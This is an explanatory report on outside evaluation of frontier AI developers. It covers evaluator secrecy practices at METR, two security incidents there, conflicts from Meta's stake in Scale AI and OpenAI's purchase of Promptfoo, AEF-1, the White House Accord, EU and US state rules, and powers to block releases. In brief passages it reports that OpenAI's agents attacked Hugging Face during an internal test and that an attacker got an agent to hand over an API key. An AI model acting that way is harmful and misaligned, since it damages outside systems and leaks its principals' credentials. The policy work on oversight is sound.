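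A ban on individual researchers working at rival developers at the same time is milder, but it still ties up scarce staff. An organisation with 12 suitable people that placed six at each of two developers would have nobody left for a third. The ban also doesn't stop researchers from taking what they remember to a rival, since they could leave one company on Friday and start at the other on Monday. A waiting period would help, but a researcher who moved between developers, with four-month placements and six-month waits, would be embedded only 40% of the time.

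Somebody also has to compare the results. If one team sees only Anthropic's information and another sees only OpenAI's, neither can say which company monitors its AI agents better. A senior colleague who reads both reports can, but information could then pass between the two clients through that person.

The other safeguard under discussion is to have the developer's employees observe the evaluator's embedded teams. This would make it harder for the teams to copy files or look into unrelated projects. But it would also show the developer which leads the evaluator was following before the evaluator knew whether they mattered, and engineers may speak less freely with a colleague watching.

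Developers can also screen an evaluator's staff, as OpenAI can with the people Transluce sends, for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Recent work for a rival might reasonably count as a conflict. But that work also lets evaluators recognise a weak safeguard because they have seen a better one elsewhere, and a strict rule would exclude the people with the most experience of this kind.

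### METR's codenames and silos

METR relies mainly on limiting who knows what. It marks each document and chat channel with one of its six secrecy levels. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff then refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab", even if everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

At METR, only the people evaluating a model can use it or read what it writes. For each evaluation, METR makes a private copy of its testing and analysis code that other staff can't open. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses.

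The rules cover some less obvious leaks. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room, and a bet on a public forecasting site can reveal what an employee knows. Even truthful denials can leak information. If staff always deny having access to a model when they don't have it, their silence about another model suggests that they have access to that one.

All this takes time and makes METR's work harder to check. A researcher who sees a strange result can't show it to the colleague who knows most about the problem unless that colleague is on the project. If someone fixes a bug in one private copy of the code, METR has to get the fix into the other copies without revealing what the first team was testing. METR reduces these problems by sharing its methods and tasks more widely than its results, so most general lessons can still spread.

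Evaluators must also keep their tests secret from clients, or comparisons between rivals will be unfair. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes private testing with AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Private testing works for a fixed set of questions, but it can't replace months of interviews and searches through internal records.

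### Two attacks on METR

Silos reduce what one careless employee can reveal, but outside attackers have a strong reason to target an organisation that several developers trust. METR (2026) explains how the two security incidents it disclosed in August happened.

In March, a researcher without sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the app that controlled them largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's public models, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

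METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use a lot of computing and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR free credits, so METR got no bill that would have shown the problem, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

In May a group of attackers tried to break into METR's systems. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR thinks the attackers wanted money and may have been seeking access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could search a database of its evaluation results. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

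That database should have contained results only from public models, but someone had added some sensitive results by mistake. These could include output from unreleased models or reasoning that developers keep hidden. The attackers had briefly probed the search tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or saw anything private. METR believes the most sensitive material, such as developers' training methods and release dates, was never exposed.

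METR's levels therefore protected information less well than they appeared to on paper, because they work only if people store the information in the right place. The information was safe partly through luck. METR has since moved its public services onto separate systems, hired a head of security, tightened its rules on personal devices and increased its monitoring. While working out the extent of the May attack, it also shut off its own staff's access to sensitive data.

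METR's openness about all this may reassure developers somewhat. But it also supports their case for keeping evaluators on company hardware, because a mistake on a researcher's personal server would then matter much less. Evaluators that accept this lose some of their own tools and let the client record what they do.

### When Meta bought half of Scale AI

Codenames and silos offer little protection if a rival buys the evaluator. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale's main business was supplying human-labelled data for training models, but it also tested them. Scale announced in *Building Trust in AI* that OpenAI was using it for red-teaming, and wrote that its work for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic gave it a view of the industry "that no other company has".

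Scale also had an official role under a February 2025 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), described in Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Developers could have Scale test their models using methods it had designed with the institute, and then choose whether to share the results with governments. Four months later, a developer using this service would have been showing its model to a company half owned by Meta.

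Google was the first big customer reported to be leaving Scale. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cited five sources who said Google planned to cut ties after news of Meta's deal with Scale. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year for training data. OpenAI's finance chief first suggested OpenAI would stay, but within days the company confirmed it was phasing out its work with Scale.

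OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence than Google's. A spokesperson said OpenAI had begun winding down its use of Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Scale also supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Scale cut jobs after the deal, but lost customers may not have been the only cause (TechRepublic, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*).

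If an evaluator is sold to one of its clients, all the others have the same reason to leave at once. An evaluator with four equal clients could then lose 75% of its income, instead of the 25% it would lose if one client left. The usual measure of dependence, each client's share of revenue, doesn't account for this risk. By that measure, Scale hadn't depended heavily on any one client. Verdict put its 2024 revenue at $870 million, of which Google supplied $150 million, or about 17%.

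Having many clients also didn't make a sale unattractive. Meta paid more than 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue, so Scale's owners could make a large net gain even if every other developer left. Clients could have negotiated contracts that let them end the work and retrieve their data after a change of ownership. But Scale's staff would still have known what they had learned, and other employees were expected to follow Wang to Meta.

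### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications and attacking them to find weaknesses. The company's page on Promptfoo now describes it as part of OpenAI. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that Promptfoo had grown to 23 people and that more than 350,000 software developers had used its tools.

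The risk of leaks is smaller at Promptfoo than at Scale. Promptfoo mostly served businesses that build products with AI, and its announcements mention no contracts to test rivals' unreleased models. Its main tool is still open source, so users can read the code and run it themselves. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised to keep supporting models from many providers.

A more realistic worry is that OpenAI could influence comparisons between its models and its rivals'. Businesses can use Promptfoo's software to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, and OpenAI now pays the people who decide which tests to add and which bugs to fix first. Anyone can check the open-source tests for bias, but missing tests are much harder to notice. OpenAI is also building Promptfoo's technology into its own platform for businesses, which gives the team a reason to work on OpenAI's products first.

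A developer may even try to buy one of its evaluators. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, and that Goodfire had turned it down. A developer can't buy shares in a nonprofit such as METR or Transluce, but it can hire the nonprofit's staff.

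## Which terms could standards or laws settle?

SecureBio got four days with GPT-6 Astra instead of the agreed five, and although it could tell the public, it had no way to recover the lost day. A standard or a law could guarantee evaluators a minimum period of access and settle other terms they now negotiate separately with each developer. As of early December 2026, evaluators have written a standard and developers have made several public pledges. The European Union has binding rules on general-purpose AI, but the Illinois law that requires outside audits doesn't apply until 2028.

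### AEF-1 and related proposals

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The Forum's founders include METR, SecureBio, Transluce, the research institute RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

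AEF-1's conditions are statements that an evaluator confirms about a particular evaluation, such as that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and a checklist covers the details. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that researchers signed in September, cites early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. All three helped found the Forum, and none is a developer. AEF-1 therefore can't make a developer give an evaluator twenty days, though it can get the evaluator to disclose that it had only four.

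Outsiders also struggle to check whether an evaluation met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were secret, so the researchers had to infer the evaluators' access and independence from public documents.

The September letter, which is addressed to developers, asks for more than AEF-1 does. It calls for embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, private conversations with staff, and a direct line to the board. Companies could redact a report only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. It doesn't specify a number of days or ask for any power over releases.

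METR's October 2026 proposals are more specific about access. METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly, including the worst outcomes that a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools, as Mother Jones reported. Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to this, while OpenAI's first assessment covers one training run.

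*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for the depth of an audit. AAL-1 is an audit of limited length, close to the best current practice. At higher levels the auditor relies less on the company's word, and AAL-4 means continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. If a developer and an evaluator agreed on a level, they would have less left to negotiate, and readers would know roughly how far to trust a clean report. But the levels don't give anyone a right to conduct an audit.

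### What the White House Accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of safeguards: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the findings and the company's response.

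The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company then agreed to set up its own safety monitoring team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also announce plans for technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date.

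The December deadline covers only the hiring of auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December for work that starts in June and still keep its promise.

According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is fair. Anthropic's paid contract with Accenture and its unpaid arrangement with METR might both count under the Accord, although they give the evaluator very different incentives. None of the commitments announced in December covers the auditor's access, its right to publish or what happens if it objects to a release.

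A company that breaks its pledge could still face legal consequences, since US consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. The law might apply to a company that never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to use against one that hired a weak auditor, because the pledge is loose.

The federal government's testing is also voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give agencies access to new models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the order rules out treating the programme as mandatory or as a form of licensing. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the confidential framework behind the programme.

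### What is law, and what is still a bill

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, the Act's term for the most serious and widespread dangers. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

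Signatories to the Code must get qualified independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

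"Adequate" and "qualified" leave much to interpretation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

MINT Lab reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a law specifically on outside audits, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. These audits can show whether a developer kept its safety commitments, but a developer with weak commitments could pass easily.

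California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can meet this requirement by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

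Other countries mostly let companies assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions counted in both groups. The provisions for independent assessment came mainly from existing rules on finance and data protection.

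The federal bills would go much further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

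### The six gaps

The table shows what evaluators can rely on for each main term. The Code of Practice appears under law because it is tied to the AI Act, although companies choose whether to sign it.

| Gap | Standard or proposal | Public commitment | Law or legally backed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The September letter asks for the access of senior risk staff | Anthropic gives METR roughly this; OpenAI decides case by case | EU Code requires "adequate" access |
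| Time | AEF-1 says 20 business days or more are often necessary | No common minimum | EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time |
| Publication | The letter would allow only limited, timed redactions | Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk findings; OpenAI can redact | EU Code limits delays for evaluators of released models; Illinois will require summaries from 2028 |
| Conflicts of interest | AEF-1 bars control by the developer and requires disclosure of other ties | The Accord calls for independence but doesn't define it | Illinois audits and EU Code evaluations must be independent |
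| Retaliation | The letter asks for protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | No common protection | EU Code protects evaluators of released models; California protects some of a developer's employees |
| Power over release | Neither AEF-1 nor the letter gives evaluators any | Developers decide | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn; the US bills are pending |

**Access** is the hardest of these terms to specify. A law could list the model versions that an evaluator must receive, but new kinds of model would soon make the list incomplete. It could instead require access to everything relevant except listed secrets, as Anthropic's agreement with METR roughly does, but somebody would then have to decide what is relevant.

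**Time** looks much easier to settle, since AEF-1 and the EU Code both mention 20 business days. But METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic has signed the Code. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 days as an example and the right amount of time depends on the risk and the method. It does show that an example doesn't guarantee evaluators that much time.

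**Publication** rules also vary in what they let readers see. For evaluators testing a released model, the Code normally lets a signatory delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which keeps the signatory from blocking it indefinitely. The Illinois law requires a summary of the audit, which could omit the evidence behind an unwelcome finding.

**Conflicts of interest** have received the most detailed criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares AEF-1 with the rules in science and medicine. The journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months, while AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. During METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in November, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could still answer "No" on the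 checklist. Readers could learn of the talks only because METR disclosed more than the checklist required.

Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but allows a rival developer to do so if the evaluator discloses the rival's stake. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still owns the shares. On the panels that write American heart disease guidelines, a member with ties to the maker of a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. AEF-1 could adopt both rules without much difficulty.

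**Retaliation** can affect a developer's staff as well as evaluators. CNBC reported that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October thought they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their explanation and said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. A law could protect employees who answer an authorised evaluator's questions, but it would have to specify what they may disclose.

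An evaluator is more likely to lose its next invitation than to be sued. Rules can't easily prevent this while developers choose their own evaluators, because a developer can always say it needed different expertise. A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed could replace the lost income, but it would not by itself restore the lost access.

**Power over release** remains with developers under all the voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to thezvi. Transluce would learn how test results inform OpenAI's decisions to release models. It could see whether OpenAI took the tests seriously, but it would have no vote on releases.

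### Fixed terms or flexible ones

The main argument for setting terms by law is that developers have most of the bargaining power. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI similarly said that the companies' efforts are good but depend on their goodwill (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

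A legal minimum would also help evaluators plan. The evaluator in the earlier example built its tailored test suite only when it was guaranteed the right to use it. A law could guarantee that right, so the evaluator would not have to negotiate for it with each developer.

Competition gives developers themselves a reason to want a common rule. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and a thorough three-week test would be worth 3 to each. A developer that waits while its rival releases loses 4, and the rival gains 4.

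| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests thoroughly** | 3 | −1 |
| **Developer releases at once** | 4 | 0 |

The table gives the first developer's payoff. Each developer does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. If a law made both wait, each would get 3. But the law would have to cover both, and a developer in another country might still release first.

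One argument for flexibility is that current evaluations are limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. A law that named today's tests could make developers keep running them after they had stopped being informative. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had already saturated by February 2026.

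A single test also can't certify a model permanently. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance, so evaluators have to repeat their tests as systems change. A rule requiring only one evaluation before release would miss some of this variation, but requiring a new one after every small update could take up the few qualified evaluators' time with trivial changes.

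Rigid duties also encourage superficial compliance. If a law requires 20 days of access but can't define good access, a developer can give evaluators 20 days with the finished model and withhold the version without safeguards, which SecureBio needed for its genetic sequence test of Sol. The environmental auditors in Gujarat already had to follow rules on certification and rotation, but many still reported false readings.

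Developers also reasonably worry about leaks. Employee-level access is much riskier when a law requires it for evaluators the company doesn't trust. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, prefers assessments "where appropriate" that are secure and suited to their purpose (*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which sets out its members' approaches). That wording leaves useful room for judgement, but it lets developers decide what is appropriate.

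These arguments apply to different terms. A term set in days is easy to check, and the right number probably won't change much from one model to the next. The same is true of a limit on publication delays, a disclosure of past employment, or an evaluator's right to say what it couldn't see. A law could set these terms without prescribing a testing method. After its pilot with four companies, METR called for clearer standards for disclosure to both the assessor and the public.

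The scope of an investigation and the effort an evaluator puts into it are much harder for a standard or law to set. A law could instead name someone to settle disputes about them, such as an outside arbiter with security clearance, who could hear the kind of appeal that Transluce now has to make within OpenAI and its foundation. Shared technical guidance can help with methods and is easier to revise than a law. For instance, NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the EU, has published voluntary best practice on automated evaluations.

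### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could combine legal force with flexible methods by licensing private verifiers, as Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed firm, and the firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Fathom promotes a version of this idea called independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, originally offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed body had certified their models.

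This would settle who is qualified and give evaluators a legal role that a developer couldn't abolish, but it would leave open what counts as an acceptable outcome. A government can't measure how close a model came to escaping human control the way it can count deaths in car crashes, so it would have to judge the verifier's methods instead. Other regulators have experience of this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites US guidance on validating laboratory tests for drugs and on methods for analysing accidents at nuclear reactors.

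The developer would still choose its verifier, so it could shop for a lenient one. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to deter a verifier from being lenient. Suppose a lenient verdict lets a verifier keep a client worth 100, while its licence is worth 1,000. If the government revokes the licence whenever it catches a lenient verdict, it has to catch more than 10% of them for leniency to be unprofitable on average. To do that, it would need its own skilled testers, and it would have to compete with verifiers and developers to hire them.

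The threat to revoke a licence is also less credible when there are few verifiers. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four very large accounting firms remained. In 2005, US prosecutors pursued one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters but settled without a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three. Frontier AI evaluation is a smaller field than auditing, and a government might hesitate to close one of two firms able to test for scheming.

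### A power to stop a release

An outside body with the right to stop a release could enforce an evaluator's objections. A developer could grant an evaluator that right by contract for one model, then decline to renew the contract before the next. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a boss who delegates a decision only lends it, because the boss can take it back. Only a law could permanently take the release decision away from the developer.

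The EU already has a limited power of this kind. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the model may have been public for months by then, and a recall does little once people have downloaded its weights. The MONITOR Act would have the regulator decide before release.

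When the evidence about a model is unclear, the outcome depends on whether the law lets a regulator block releases or requires developers to get approval first. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models and reaches a firm conclusion on 60 of them in time. Of the other 40, 4 are dangerous. If developers may release any model the regulator hasn't blocked, all 40 go out, whereas if they need approval, all 40 wait, including the 36 safe ones. Developers therefore benefit from withholding information under the blocking rule, but under the approval rule they delay their own products by doing so.

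Economists have long discussed a drawback of regulatory approval for drugs. A regulator gets the blame if it approves a harmful product, because the victims are visible, but if it delays a useful one, the people who would have benefited may never know. A regulator of AI models may be too cautious for the same reason, especially if the law doesn't set a deadline for its decision. But a deadline could bring back the pressure that evaluators face now when a release date approaches and a test is unfinished.

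Lawmakers also have to define what counts as a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a power covering only public releases would not have applied. If the law also covered internal use, the regulator might have to decide whether researchers could run each new snapshot, which could mean many decisions a week at a large developer. If the regulator blocked a model, the developer could retrain it slightly and apply again. The law would then need a rule for how much of the evaluation to repeat, and nobody yet knows how to predict which small changes in training will make a model dangerous.
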